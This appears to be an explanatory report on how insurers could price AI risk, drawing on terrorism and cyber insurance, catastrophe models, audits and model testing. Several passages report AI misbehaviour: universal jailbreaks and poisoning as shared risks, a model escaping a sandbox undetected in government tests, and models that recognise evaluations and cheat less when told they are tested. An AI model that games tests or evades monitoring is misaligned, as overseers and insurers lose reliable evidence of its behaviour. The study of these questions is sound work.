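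The models were good at this narrower task. They let insurers see how much exposure they had in any one place, which many could not do in 2001. The President's Working Group on Financial Markets partly credits the models for the market's recovery. The share of companies that bought terrorism cover rose from 27 percent in 2003 to 58 percent in 2005, while prices generally fell. But a federal law also limited insurers' losses in those years, so it is hard to say how much the models contributed.

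The frequency estimates are much harder to defend, because there have been too few large attacks in the United States to check them against. Ulrich argued that the number of successful attacks was less uncertain than the number of hurricanes that reach land. Fifty tropical storms could form in one season, but terrorists could not plan fifty major attacks without anyone being arrested. That is a good reason to expect few attacks in a year, but a single attack could still bankrupt some insurers.

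Nuclear power is a more encouraging case of pricing with little data. Trout cites a 1981 study that inferred an accident rate from insurers' premiums, about one serious accident in 400 years of reactor operation. The latest government-commissioned estimate was one in 20,000 years. A 1992 review of actual events found that the insurers' rate was closer. Some of the difference may have come from an ambiguity load in the premiums. Nuclear insurers also send engineers to inspect each plant, while terrorism modellers had no comparable way to examine the source of the risk.

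Trout, who works for a company in the AI insurance business, concludes that insurers price uncertain risks competently once they recognise them and fail mainly on risks they never considered. Life insurers, for example, had modelled pandemics and came through COVID-19 fairly well, while insurers that covered business interruption took heavy losses. Terrorism fits this pattern less neatly, because insurers had already paid for two large bombings before 2001 and still charged nothing extra for the risk. AI insurers could likewise know about a shared cause of loss and fail to include it in their prices.

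### What could link AI losses

The most obvious shared cause is a model that many customers use. Trout and colleagues estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply over 80 percent of deployments, so a flaw at one developer could quickly reach a large part of the economy. In 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o so flattering that it reinforced some users' delusions, and withdrew the update a week later. Customers can also lose a model altogether, as they did in June 2026 when Anthropic suspended public access to two models.

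The 80 percent figure measures deployments, not insured losses, and is shared among three developers. If they split it equally, a failure at one would reach about 27 percent of deployments. If 27 percent replaces 60 percent in the invented book, with the failure's probability at 0.8 percent and the expected loss still at $100 million, the 1-in-200 loss is about $2.75 billion and the premium about $310 million. That premium is much less than $572 million but nearly three times the price for independent losses.

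The number could fall further because each developer runs several families of models that fail in different ways, and because most companies that build AI applications keep a backup from another provider, according to Trout and colleagues. A backup helps most when the main model is unavailable, and less when that model has already spent a week approving payments it should have refused.

A common vulnerability could affect several developers at once, so switching to another provider might not help. Trout and colleagues list several candidates:

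- poisoned data that enters the training of many models;
- universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that defeat the safeguards of many models;
- malicious instructions that spread from one AI agent to another;
- a flaw in the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools and data.

Researchers have demonstrated attacks of this kind, but none has yet caused a major loss. Developers also replace and repair their systems quickly, which gives a hidden flaw less time to spread. Software built on the models can be vulnerable too. One flaw could have exposed customer data through every agent on Salesforce's Agentforce platform.

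A cloud outage is the easiest of these events to model. Amazon, Microsoft and Google provide roughly 60 percent of the cloud services that AI agents run on, and cyber insurers have modelled such outages for years. Even without a technical fault, a court ruling that widens developers' liability could raise the cost of many claims at once. Agents from different companies could also react to one another and amplify an error, as trading algorithms have done in stock market crashes.

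A new model can also increase losses just by being more capable. Trout and colleagues make this point about Anthropic's Mythos, which is exceptionally good at hacking. If criminals obtained a model like it, claims could rise across an insurer's whole cyber book. The government's classified test bears more directly on this shared cause than on any of the others.

### What an AI catastrophe model would need

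The classified results would belong in the hazard module, where they could help a modeller estimate how damaging an AI-assisted cyberattack might be. They would be of little use for predicting a cloud outage or a court ruling. The modeller would also have to keep up with the technology. RMS updated its terrorism model once a year. If the length of task that AI agents can finish alone doubles every four months, it grows eightfold in that time.

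The exposure module needs a record of which policyholders depend on which models, cloud providers and outside tools, which insurers can compile without government secrets. Trout and colleagues say nobody tracks this systematically, but an insurer could start by asking applicants. It could then cap its total limits for customers of one AI developer, just as terrorism insurers capped their exposure around a landmark. This cap would be less precise than a geographic one, because a company may use several models and may not know which ones its software suppliers use. It also would not contain losses from a jailbreak that worked on every developer's models.

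For the vulnerability module, an insurer would have to estimate how much a policyholder loses when its AI fails. This depends on what the AI is allowed to do and how quickly staff can stop it. The financial module has a more basic problem, since most AI exposure is silent cover, meaning that the policy does not mention AI and the modeller cannot be sure whether it would pay. CyberCube's grid of AI events and policy types would help organise this work.

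In July 2026 Trout and colleagues wrote that much of this modelling did not yet exist. They want modelling firms and universities to develop detailed AI disaster scenarios, with estimates of the 1-in-100 or 1-in-250 loss. They also suggest that the US Treasury's insurance office ask insurers to model an AI-enabled terrorist attack. They estimate that at most 50 people worldwide work full time on failures among interacting agents. For now, insurers that offer AI cover exclude large outages at model providers and keep their limits in the tens of millions of dollars, below the $100 million the developer in the opening case wants.

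## What cyber insurers did when they could not see the risk

Cyber insurers began in a similar position. When they started selling cover against hacking and data breaches, they had few past claims to learn from and could not see inside an applicant's network. They set prices anyway, kept coverage limits modest and adjusted both as claims came in. Cyber insurance has been profitable in most years. But in 2020 and 2021 a wave of ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment, showed how little insurers knew about their customers.

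### Prices borrowed from other lines

Insurers licensed by a US state must file their policies, application forms and pricing formulas with that state's regulator. For *Content analysis of cyber insurance policies*, Romanosky, Ablon and colleagues (2019) collected 235 of these filings from New York, Pennsylvania and California, dated 2007 to 2017. In 56 of them, the insurer explained how it set its prices.

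Many of those insurers admitted they had no credible loss data. Some used industry surveys and academic reports, and others relied on their underwriters' judgement. One had received no claims in three years. Another took its loss trend from ten years of fiduciary liability insurance, which covers people who manage pensions and other benefit plans, because those policies had similar limits and the insurer expected claims to develop similarly.

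Several insurers started from their competitors' prices. Insurance professionals told Romanosky and colleagues that this was common and appropriate, and it can be sensible if the competitor has more claims data. Romanosky, Ablon and colleagues were more critical, translating the practice as "We're using someone else's guess" in *Content Analysis of Cyber Insurance Policies*, their slides for an earlier stage of the work.

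The simplest pricing formulas charged every customer the same premium, so a small firm with excellent security paid as much as one with none. In one example from the slides, the insurer assumed a 0.2 percent yearly chance of a computer attack that would cost $49,800, for an expected loss of $99.60. It charged $153, which left 35 percent of the premium after expected losses.

Insurers used more elaborate formulas for larger customers. In another example, a company with $200 million in assets starts from a base premium of $7,000. A $10 million limit multiplies that by 4.786. If the company is a hospital, an industry factor of 1.2 brings the premium to about $40,200. One Californian insurer also had a factor for security policies, which ran from 0.8 for applicants that had a written policy and reviewed it every year to 1.2 for those that did neither. Applied to the hospital, that factor would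 put the premium between about $32,200 and $48,200, but the insurer could not tell from the hospital's answers whether its staff followed the policy.

Of the 69 pricing schedules that Romanosky and colleagues analysed, 39 took account of the applicant's security. The other 30 used a flat rate or adjusted only for things like size, industry and past claims.

The application forms had similar gaps. Together they covered 118 topics, with a median of 26 questions per form. Insurers asked more about the data a company held than about its technology. That focus was reasonable while the typical claim was a data breach, since the cost of a breach depends partly on the number of records stolen. It is less useful for ransomware, where much of the cost depends on how long the business is shut down. Only one form had a question about security spending, and few had one about two-factor login, which requires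 a second proof of identity besides a password.

### The ransomware losses of 2020 and 2021

Insurers judge a line of business by its loss ratio, which is claims as a percentage of premiums. Trout gives 40 to 60 percent as the usual target. A ratio above 90 percent means the insurer either charged too little or had an unexpectedly bad year.

The average loss ratio of the 20 largest cyber insurers rose from 44.6 percent in 2019 to 66.9 percent in 2020, according to the *Cyber Supplement 2020 Report* (2021) from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the organisation of US state insurance regulators. Individual insurers' ratios ranged from 24.6 to 114.1 percent. For policies that cover only cyber risk, the rating agency Fitch put the 2020 ratio at 73 percent, against an average of 42 percent over the previous five years. Carrier Management (2021) reported that the average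 payment on a closed claim under these policies rose from $145,000 to $359,000.

Insurers raised prices quickly. Ayers (2021) cites increases of 15 to 50 percent from the last quarter of 2020. The NAIC's *Report on the Cybersecurity Insurance Market* (2025) shows that total US premiums grew 61 percent in 2021 and 48 percent in 2022. The number of policies fell almost 7 percent in 2021, so the growth that year did not come from new customers. Much of it came from surplus lines insurers, which are exempt from some state rules on policies and rates. Their premiums tripled in 2021, while those of state-licensed insurers rose by about a quarter.

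| Year | US cyber loss ratio | Insurers covered |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 32.4% | Industry, as given by Trout |
| 2019 | 44.6% | 20 largest, from the NAIC |
| 2020 | 66.9% | 20 largest, from the NAIC |
| 2024 | 48.7% | Whole market, from AM Best's figures in Reinsurance News |
| 2025 | 53.0% | Whole market, from AM Best's figures in Reinsurance News |

Trout blames the pandemic for the losses. Employees moved to remote work almost overnight, IT departments were unprepared and criminals took advantage. On this view, insurers priced cyber risk competently, and their only failure was not foreseeing a pandemic. In their later report, Trout and colleagues put more weight on the insurers' own conduct. They argue that if competition had not made underwriters lax, underwriters could have demanded two-factor login earlier and reduced the surge in losses. Both explanations can be true, because the pandemic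 increased the number of attacks and weak controls let more of them succeed. But loss ratios appear to have been rising before the pandemic, which suggests it was not the only cause.

### What insurers asked for afterwards

After the losses, underwriters could insist on better security because companies could find few cheaper policies elsewhere. Multi-factor authentication became a common condition of cover. Insurers also offered lower limits and looked for ways to check what applicants told them.

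Insurers had good reason to check applicants' answers. Joerg Proeve, a former chief operating officer of a cyber insurance agency, recalls in Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* that applicants would tick "yes" to multi-factor login and "half the time they didn't have it deployed properly". This is one practitioner's recollection, not a measured rate. Some of the wrong answers were probably honest mistakes, since a company may protect its email with a second login step and forget about an old remote-access system.

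The main new tool was the outside scan. Software checks the parts of an applicant's network that anyone can reach over the internet and looks for open ports (entry points for connections), faulty security certificates and signs of malware. A scan takes minutes and does not depend on the applicant's honesty or knowledge. It also shows the insurer some of what a criminal would see when choosing a target. Trout and colleagues add that large cloud companies now share information about their customers' security settings. This made it profitable to insure smaller businesses, while large companies still get a more thorough review.

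Inspections inside the network are harder to arrange. Companies fear that an insurer will use what it finds to refuse a claim. Proeve writes that insurers also worry that a customer may sue them for negligence if they discover a weakness and do nothing about it. Some insurers therefore prefer not to know about weaknesses in a customer's network.

The fall in loss ratios after 2021 is weak evidence that security controls reduce claims, because prices rose at the same time. Even without any improvement in security, a 50 percent price rise would bring a loss ratio of 66.9 percent down to 44.6 percent, its 2019 level.

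Claims figures for 2024 are more informative but mixed. The NAIC counted nearly 50,000 claims, almost 40 percent more than the year before. Yet average ransom payments by US clients of the broker Aon fell by 77 percent, which the NAIC attributes to better controls and negotiation. Controls such as reliable backups may do more to limit the cost of an attack than to prevent it, though the 77 percent figure does not separate their effect from that of negotiation. The number of claims is also a poor measure of loss, since insurers closed nearly three times as many claims without payment as with payment.

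To measure the effect of one control, an insurer has to compare similar companies with and without it, but false answers distort the comparison. Suppose multi-factor login cuts the yearly chance of a claim from 4 percent to 2 percent, but half the companies that report having it do not. The companies that answered "yes" will then have a claim rate of 3 percent, and the control will look half as effective as it is. With 500 companies in each group, the insurer would expect 15 claims from those that answered "yes" and 20 from those that answered "no", a difference that could easily be due to chance. An outside scan solves this problem only for the controls it can detect.

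Insurers also passed much of the risk to reinsurers. The NAIC cites research that insurers handed over 50 to 65 percent of global cyber premiums in 2022, mostly through quota share agreements, in which the reinsurer takes a fixed share of both premiums and claims. This protected individual insurers but concentrated the risk, because five reinsurers hold about 62 percent of the cyber reinsurance market. If one of them withdrew, many insurers would have to sell less cyber coverage.

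Reinsurers gained a wider view of the risk because they receive claims data from many insurers. Primary insurers were slower to share their data. Trout and colleagues note that US law already allowed them to pool claims data, but each hoped its own records would give it an edge. In 2021 several large insurers formed CyberAcuView, which combines its members' data and shares the analysis with them.

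Insured businesses still bear much of the loss from a breach. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that the policy pays only 28 percent of the cost of the average breach. Cyber insurance is therefore stable partly because it covers so little of the loss.

### NotPetya and the CrowdStrike outage

An insurer can have better information about each customer and still not know how many of them could suffer a loss at once. Two events have caused losses at many companies at the same time. In June 2017, attackers hid destructive software called NotPetya in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program, and it spread through the networks of companies around the world. The White House estimated the total damage at about $10 billion. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed millions of Windows computers. The analytics firm Parametrix estimated that the crashes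 cost the largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, about $5.4 billion.

Trout puts insured losses at $3 billion for NotPetya and, on early estimates, $400 million to $1.5 billion for CrowdStrike. Because the US cyber loss ratio was only 32.4 percent in 2017 and premiums stayed stable, Trout concludes that cyber insurers had priced such events fairly well.

The figures for NotPetya do not support that conclusion. Romanosky and colleagues put US cyber premiums at roughly $2 billion a year at the time. A loss ratio of 32.4 percent means total claims of about $650 million, so most of the $3 billion must have fallen outside US cyber policies. Some of it fell on property insurers. The drug company Merck alone claimed $1.4 billion under property policies, which its insurers argued did not cover acts of war. The loss ratio in cyber insurance was low partly because other insurers, who had never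 charged for the risk, bore some of the loss. The same could happen with AI, where most of the exposure is also silent.

The CrowdStrike outage is better evidence for Trout's view. Even the highest estimate of the insured loss was about a tenth of global cyber premiums in 2024, which were nearly $15 billion. US cyber insurance prices had begun to fall before the outage and kept falling after it. But CrowdStrike issued a fix within hours, and no attacker was trying to keep the computers offline.

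### How modellers estimate a cyber catastrophe

Cyber catastrophe models follow the same steps as hurricane models. The modeller invents events such as a cloud outage or a self-spreading virus instead of storms. The model also needs data on which policyholders use which cloud providers and software, just as a hurricane model needs a map of buildings. Outside scans can supply some of this data. The model then estimates how long each company would be out of action, what that would cost and how much its policy would pay.

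Small differences in these assumptions can have large effects on estimated claims. Suppose 400 of an insurer's customers depend on one cloud provider, and each loses $50,000 for every hour the provider is offline. Their policies start to pay after a waiting period of ten hours. A modeller who assumes a 24-hour outage would expect each policy to pay for 14 hours, for total claims of $280 million. A modeller who assumes a 12-hour outage would expect each policy to pay for two hours, for a total of $40 million, one-seventh as much.

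Cyber modellers can check their assumptions against only a handful of large events, while hurricane modellers have a long record of storms. The makers of the software that caused each cyber event have since changed it. A computer virus also does not weaken with distance as a storm does.

Published estimates of losses from a cyber catastrophe range from about $24 billion to more than $1 trillion for the United States alone, but they measure different things. The trillion-dollar figures cover losses to the whole economy over five years, while the lowest covers only insured losses in selected scenarios. In 2023 the insurer Coalition put the 1-in-250 insured loss for the United States at $30 billion. Trout thinks the estimates may agree to within a factor of ten once adjusted for such differences.

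A factor of ten is still a wide range for setting capital. A $30 billion loss would use up more than three years of US cyber premiums at their 2024 level, and a $3 billion loss about four months. Insurers would have to run several of the models on the same policies to find out how far the models really disagree.

**Catastrophe bonds** partly test the models. Investors lend money to an insurer through a bond at a high interest rate, and if a specified catastrophe happens, the insurer keeps some or all of the money to pay claims. Unlike a modeller, the investors lose money if the estimate of the risk is too low. The NAIC dates the first dedicated cyber bond to 2023, with more in 2024, and describes such bonds as a small but growing part of the market.

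The price of a cyber catastrophe bond is hard to interpret. Suppose a bond pays 10 percentage points above a safe interest rate and its modelled expected loss is 2 percent a year. Investors may accept the model and want 8 points for the risk of a large loss, or they may think the true expected loss is 5 percent. Comparing the bond with a hurricane bond that has the same modelled loss would help, because any extra interest on the cyber bond would be partly an ambiguity load. Even then, investors' judgment is not fully independent of the catastrophe models, because they study them before buying.

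### Mythos and the 2026 market

When Anthropic announced Mythos on 7 April 2026, it said that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The announcement cast doubt on whether cyber insurers could still rely on the claims data they had spent years collecting. According to Insurance Times (2026), Tracey-Lee Kus, who runs Aon's Global Broking Centre, told a conference that month that historical claim frequency was no longer a sufficient guide. Insurers sell 12-month policies and expect to have time to observe losses and change their prices, but faster attacks may leave them too little time. Tristan Fletcher, an insurance technology founder, was more concerned about accumulation risk, the risk that many policyholders who use the same software could suffer losses at once.

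Insurers discussed policy wordings before they changed prices. Three weeks after the announcement, *Cyber insurers reassess AI exposure as Mythos shifts focus to policy coverage* (Garlick, 2026) quoted the broker George Grimshaw, who expected changes to exclusions and thought insurers might stop covering AI-enabled attacks. Other brokers were calmer. Tom Dryden of McGill and Partners expected AI to do more to turn unskilled hackers into credible ones than to make the best attacks more sophisticated. Sam Cheshire of Gallagher pointed out that defenders use AI too. These forecasts do not show how many insurers later changed their policies.

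Meanwhile, US cyber insurance prices fell in the first quarter of 2026 for the eighth quarter in a row, according to AM Best figures in Insurance Journal's *US Cyber Insurance Market Sees Flat Premium* (2026). That quarter ended a week before the Mythos announcement, but an AM Best analyst quoted by Reinsurance News in the summer said the decline was still accelerating. The agency contrasted this with the ransomware surge, when rising losses led to higher prices at once. Risk & Insurance's *Global Cyber Insurance Market Holds Stable Outlook Despite Softening Rates* (2026) reported that AM Best nevertheless kept its outlook for the global cyber market at "stable" in late July, because demand was strong and the business was still profitable.

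Insurers' margin for error has shrunk, though. If claims rose by 10 percent and prices fell by another 5 percent, the 2025 loss ratio of 53 percent would rise to about 61 percent, just above the usual target range. Insurers could respond by requiring customers to install security updates faster. But insurers are competing for customers, as falling prices show, and a company that dislikes the requirement can switch to another insurer. Rapid updating is also risky, since the CrowdStrike outage began with an update.

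Loss ratios cannot yet show whether Mythos has made a difference. AM Best published the latest yearly figures in June 2026, and they cover 2025, before Mythos was announced. If it keeps to that schedule, the first full-year figures that include Mythos will come out in mid-2027. Even those will be incomplete, because third-party claims, which are rising by about 30 percent, take longer to settle than a company's own losses.

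Ordinary swings in claims will also make any effect hard to detect. Chubb, the largest US cyber insurer in 2025, received about 15 claims per 100 large-company policies in 2024 and about 10 in 2025, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Its average claim from a small business fell from about $215,000 to $142,000, while the average from a mid-sized one rose from about $619,000 to $759,000. If the large-company rate went back up to 15 per 100 in 2026, the cause could be Mythos or ordinary variation, since the rate was about that high in 2024.

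### What carries over to AI

An insurer can use some of these methods without knowing much about the risk. It can cap its limits, buy reinsurance, change its prices every year and require particular controls. Trout and colleagues mention the "rule of two", under which an AI agent may do no more than two of three things: process untrusted input, access private data, and communicate externally or make important changes. An agent that reads incoming emails and customer files could not send anything out, so an attacker who hid instructions in an email could not use it to leak the files.

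Like multi-factor login, the rule is simple enough for an application form. It also has the same weakness, because an applicant may answer "yes" without knowing every permission its agents have. Cyber insurers could partly make up for unreliable answers with outside scans, but Proeve argues that this will not work for AI. Testing a public chatbot may show how well it resists malicious instructions, but not which payments an agent can approve, which data it can reach or when it must ask a human.

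Data sharing may be easier for AI than it was in cyber insurance. Trout and colleagues argue that figures such as how often a model invents facts contain no personal information and do not help attackers. They say the same about the failure rates of classifiers, the filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs. The claim about attackers is less convincing for filters meant to stop criminals from using a model for hacking, because a published failure rate could show them which model to try.

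An outside scan of the frontier developer that wants $100 million of cover would still be worth doing. It might find an exposed server through which thieves could reach the new model, but it would not show what they could do with the model once they had it.

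## What an underwriter can find out about a frontier model

An outside scan covers only the developer's network. For evidence about the model, an underwriter can read benchmark scores, the developer's safety documents, government test results, audit certificates and incident databases, or arrange new tests. Most of these sources were not made for insurers, and few give a number that can go directly into the premium formula.

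### Gallagher Re's case against benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which testers compare models. In a June 2026 white paper, *Anthropic's Fourth Way*, the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re argued that benchmarks are a poor basis for underwriting. Ed Pocock, the broker's global head of cyber security, told Global Reinsurance that insurers care about "how models fail, how often they fail" and whether many policyholders could suffer the same failure. A model can score highly on a benchmark and still invent facts or decide similar cases differently.

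Scores have also become less informative. Developers increasingly train models on benchmark material, which raises scores without making the models more reliable, and many top scores are now close to the maximum. Risk & Insurance's *Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market* (2026) gives two of the white paper's examples: Gemini 3.1 Pro gets about 95 percent on GPQA Diamond, a test of scientific reasoning, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet gets about 98 percent on HumanEval, a programming test. When two customers' models score almost the same, an insurer can hardly use the scores to charge one more than the other.

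Small differences between scores near the maximum could matter in principle, since a model that is right 98 percent of the time makes twice as many errors as one that is right 99 percent. But some of those last errors may be faults in the test, and a science exam has little in common with the work a business gives its AI. Trout and colleagues recommend benchmarks more for sorting applications and spotting trends than for pricing a particular system.

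The white paper also argues that if a model "cannot be independently evaluated, it cannot be meaningfully priced". Pocock describes Mythos as the first of a new category of model, which the developer gives to selected partners but neither publishes nor sells openly. Insurers and the evaluators they rely on cannot test such a model themselves. Insurers may instead treat the developer's size and brand as signs of safety, which would steer customers towards the same few companies and increase accumulation risk. They may also charge for their uncertainty, in effect adding an ambiguity load.

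That conclusion is too strong, because insurers have priced nuclear accidents and terrorism on little evidence, with low limits and high premiums. A company that cannot get Mythos will have no losses from using it, so restricted access matters mainly for Anthropic's own liability and for cyber policies. For cyber policies, underwriters can use OpenAI's publicly available GPT-5.5 as a substitute. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, found that it performed about as well as Mythos on the same hacking tests.

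### What developers and governments publish

A system card can help an underwriter with specific questions. Anthropic's card for Mythos 5 reports the best result so far on an outside company's test of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the AI reads. That result is relevant to a deployer whose agent opens emails from strangers. Other results are harder to use. A version of Mythos 5.1 scored within the range of one of Anthropic's thresholds for harmful manipulation, but Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and used simulated people as targets.

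The Mythos 5.1 card also mentions rare cases of misbehaviour that Anthropic caught while monitoring its own staff's use of the model. These cases are closer to what an insurer needs because they come from real work. To calculate a rate of misbehaviour, the underwriter would have to ask how many cases there were and in how many tasks.

Developers' risk reports are more useful for estimating the size of a loss than its frequency. In its April 2026 report on Mythos Preview, the first version of Mythos, Anthropic (2026) describes specific pathways by which the model could cause harm. An underwriter can turn each pathway into a loss scenario and estimate its cost. *Insurance of Agentic AI* (Zhu, 2026) similarly argues that developers' evaluations in general show how losses could occur but do not replace claims experience.

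Government tests have the advantage that developers do not assess their own models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has studied more than 30 frontier systems. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, AISI could get past the safeguards of every system it tested, but the time its experts needed to find a universal jailbreak rose about 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. An insurer could reasonably expect the extra time to discourage casual criminals, but it would still have to guess how many determined ones remain.

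These tests often involve few attempts. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview completed the simulated attack "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10 tries. This shows the model can complete the attack, but its true success rate could be anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent.

The conditions of a test matter as much as its size. For AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), researchers told models to break out of a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what a program can reach. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45 percent of its attempts. It refused to try in 64 percent of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16 percent of all runs. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, so neither the 45 percent nor the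 16 percent figure is the failure rate of the product that customers buy.

AISI needs the developer's cooperation to test a model before release. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, reports that Anthropic refused to cooperate for Mythos 5.1, although AISI got early access to Mythos 5.2. An insurer therefore cannot count on a government test for every model, even in a country that publishes its test results.

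### Audits and incident records

An audit checks a company against a written standard. Trout and colleagues compare four standards and frameworks, which differ widely in how much they demand. ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, requires a company to define and document how it tests its systems but sets no pass mark. AIUC-1, from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), requires particular safeguards, such as filters that check an AI's answers against source documents. It also requires outside testers to confirm every quarter that the system reaches set scores.

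Three of the comparison's authors, including the lead author, disclose that they work for AIUC. Anyone can check the differences in the published standards, but these don't show whether AIUC-1's stricter requirements reduce losses. AIUC-1 dates only from 2025, so insurers have had little time to compare the claims of certified and uncertified companies. They would need such a comparison to justify discounts like those cyber insurers give for good security, which Trout and colleagues put at up to 25 percent.

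AIUC-1 also has no controls for the companies that supply the underlying models, so a certificate gives an underwriter evidence about the deployer but almost none about the frontier developer.

Incident databases help an insurer list what can go wrong. But Trout and colleagues know of few public databases that record what an incident cost, and an insurer can't calculate an incident rate without also knowing how often people used the system. Insurers can often estimate costs from similar human mistakes. For example, a chatbot that copies a copyrighted text creates much the same legal risk as an employee who does so.

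### Test results in place of claims history

Insurers can also commission their own tests. Freddie Scarratt of Gallagher Re told an industry panel that insurers can study lawsuits to estimate how often losses happen and what they cost, or "plug into people's AI systems and stress-test them", according to The Royal Gazette.

Trout and colleagues favour the second approach. They propose three kinds of test besides benchmarks:

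- **Performance evaluations** give the system the kind of work it will do in practice and count its errors.
- **Red teaming** sets experts to attack the system, to find out how badly it can fail.
- **Chaos testing** deliberately breaks one part of a system, for example by feeding one agent's false output to the others, to see whether the failure spreads.

An actuarial table shows how often each kind of loss has happened. A performance evaluation can produce a similar table from simulated work, so the insurer doesn't have to wait years for claims. The evaluation also describes the applicant's current system, while industry claims data would average over many systems, some of them obsolete.

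Gallagher Re only partly disagrees. Its white paper objects to fixed benchmarks but recommends tests that use realistic inputs, include attacks on the model and are repeated as models change. Both approaches depend on access to the model, and Trout and colleagues suggest lower premiums for applicants who allow deeper testing.

Testing also costs money. Gallagher Re reports that one run of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a set of benchmarks, cost just under $5,000 for Claude Opus 4.6. That is trivial for a $100 million policy, but a small business may pay less than $5,000 for all its cover.

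### From a failure rate to a yearly loss

Suppose a freight company uses an AI agent to fill in its clients' customs declarations. If the agent enters the wrong tariff code, a client may have to pay a penalty and may claim the money back from the freight company, whose liability insurer pays.

The insurer tests the agent on 1,000 past declarations with known correct answers, and the agent gets 5 wrong, a failure rate of 0.5 percent. The company expects to file 400,000 declarations in the coming year, so the insurer expects 2,000 wrong ones. Customs officers will miss many of these, and some clients will not claim. If 2 percent of the errors lead to a paid claim, there will be 40 claims. At $5,000 each, the expected loss is $200,000.

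| Step | Estimate | Plausible range | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures per declaration | 0.5% | 0.16% to 1.2% | Small test |
| Declarations per year | 400,000 | 300,000 to 600,000 | Business forecast |
| Share of failures that cause a paid claim | 2% | 1% to 4% | Unknown behaviour of officials and clients |
| Cost per claim | $5,000 | $3,000 to $8,000 | Few comparable claims |
| **Expected yearly loss** | **$200,000** | **$14,000 to $2.3 million** | All of the above |

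The last range assumes that every estimate is wrong in the same direction, which is unlikely. Even so, a test result that looks precise can lead to a very imprecise price.

The insurer can reduce the first two errors before it sells the policy. A test on 20,000 declarations with 100 failures would narrow the estimated failure rate to between about 0.4 and 0.6 percent. The insurer can also charge per declaration, so the premium varies with volume. The Edinburgh Futures Institute suggests usage-based pricing like this, and Trout and colleagues want model providers to supply the usage figures. The range for the expected loss would then shrink to between about $50,000 and $780,000.

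The remaining error comes from the last two steps, which no test of the AI can measure because they depend on customs officers, clients and courts. But the insurer would soon have claims to learn from. If 40 arrive in the first year, it can estimate the yearly number to within roughly a third. For routine errors like these, the insurer has to rely on test results only until it has a claims history.

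### How performance cover is priced

Some insurers avoid the uncertainty about claims by specifying in the contract which model errors they will pay for. Munich Re, a large reinsurer, sold its first AI policy in 2018, for a model that detects fraud. Its aiSure cover can back a developer's promise that such a model will catch fraudulent transactions. If the model misses one, Munich Re pays the loss, and nobody has to prove legal liability.

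Munich Re's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes how the company assesses an applicant. Its specialists first examine how the developer built the model and how the developer monitors and updates it, looking for problems such as unrepresentative training data. They then use the model's past results to estimate how likely it is to underperform. The premium depends on the quality of the model and the stability of its performance.

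An invented example shows why a stable error rate matters. A car factory's inspection model makes 10,000 checks a year, and the insurer pays if the model gets more than 1 percent of them wrong. If the true error rate is 0.8 percent, the chance of a payment in any one year is a little over 1 percent. If the error rate drifts up to 1 percent, that chance rises to nearly 50 percent.

Slides from the Casualty Actuarial Society (2023) distinguish two causes of drift. The inputs may change, for example if the factory introduces a paint colour that was not in the model's training data. The right answer may also change, for example if the factory starts counting smaller scratches as defects. An insurer that prices only the measured error rate will undercharge for both kinds of drift.

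Munich Re now also offers this cover through another insurer, Mosaic. Their policies can pay up to €15 million when a system misses an agreed accuracy target, according to The Royal Gazette's *Insurers begin covering AI mistakes as adoption spreads*. Munich Re describes AI performance cover as suited to frequent, small losses, in contrast to policies for catastrophic ones. The cover also works best where someone can check the AI's answer, which is easy for a missed fraud or a scratched door but much harder for an agent that negotiates contracts.

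### Models that suspect a test

The calculation for the customs agent assumes that the agent behaves the same way in a test as at work. A spam filter does, but a frontier model may recognise the test and behave differently. In 96 percent of runs in AISI's pre-release testing, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that test awareness in Chinese models rose from near zero to almost US levels within a few months.

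A model that considers this possibility may still behave normally, so the insurer needs to know how much its behaviour changes. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a blog post by peralice (2026), reports a small experiment in which Claude Fable 5.2 was given a task that tempted it to cheat. It cheated in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when the instructions included a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57 to 53 percent. The blogger calls the findings very tentative, and they come from a single artificial task.

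If the customs agent's test had understated its failures as much, the true expected loss would be about $1 million instead of $200,000. But tests can also overstate failures. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) found that all six models it studied behaved worse in safety tests than in similar real situations. Telling a model that it was being evaluated did not significantly change its results, but telling it what the test was for did. The right purpose and a wrong one moved the results in opposite directions. An insurer therefore cannot correct for test awareness with a standard surcharge.

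Developers could publish more about how awareness of being tested affects a model's behavior. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that Anthropic linked test awareness to a concrete choice by Mythos 5.2 in 43 percent of its audit transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. The system card gives little indication of whether those choices made the model look safer or more dangerous.

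A model may behave differently when it is being tested, but for routine work an insurer can largely avoid this problem by checking real output. If the insurer picks 2,000 customs declarations at random after an AI agent has filed them, the agent cannot have treated those 2,000 differently from the rest. The freight company using the agent would have to agree to this, and the insurer would get the results only after it had sold the first policy.

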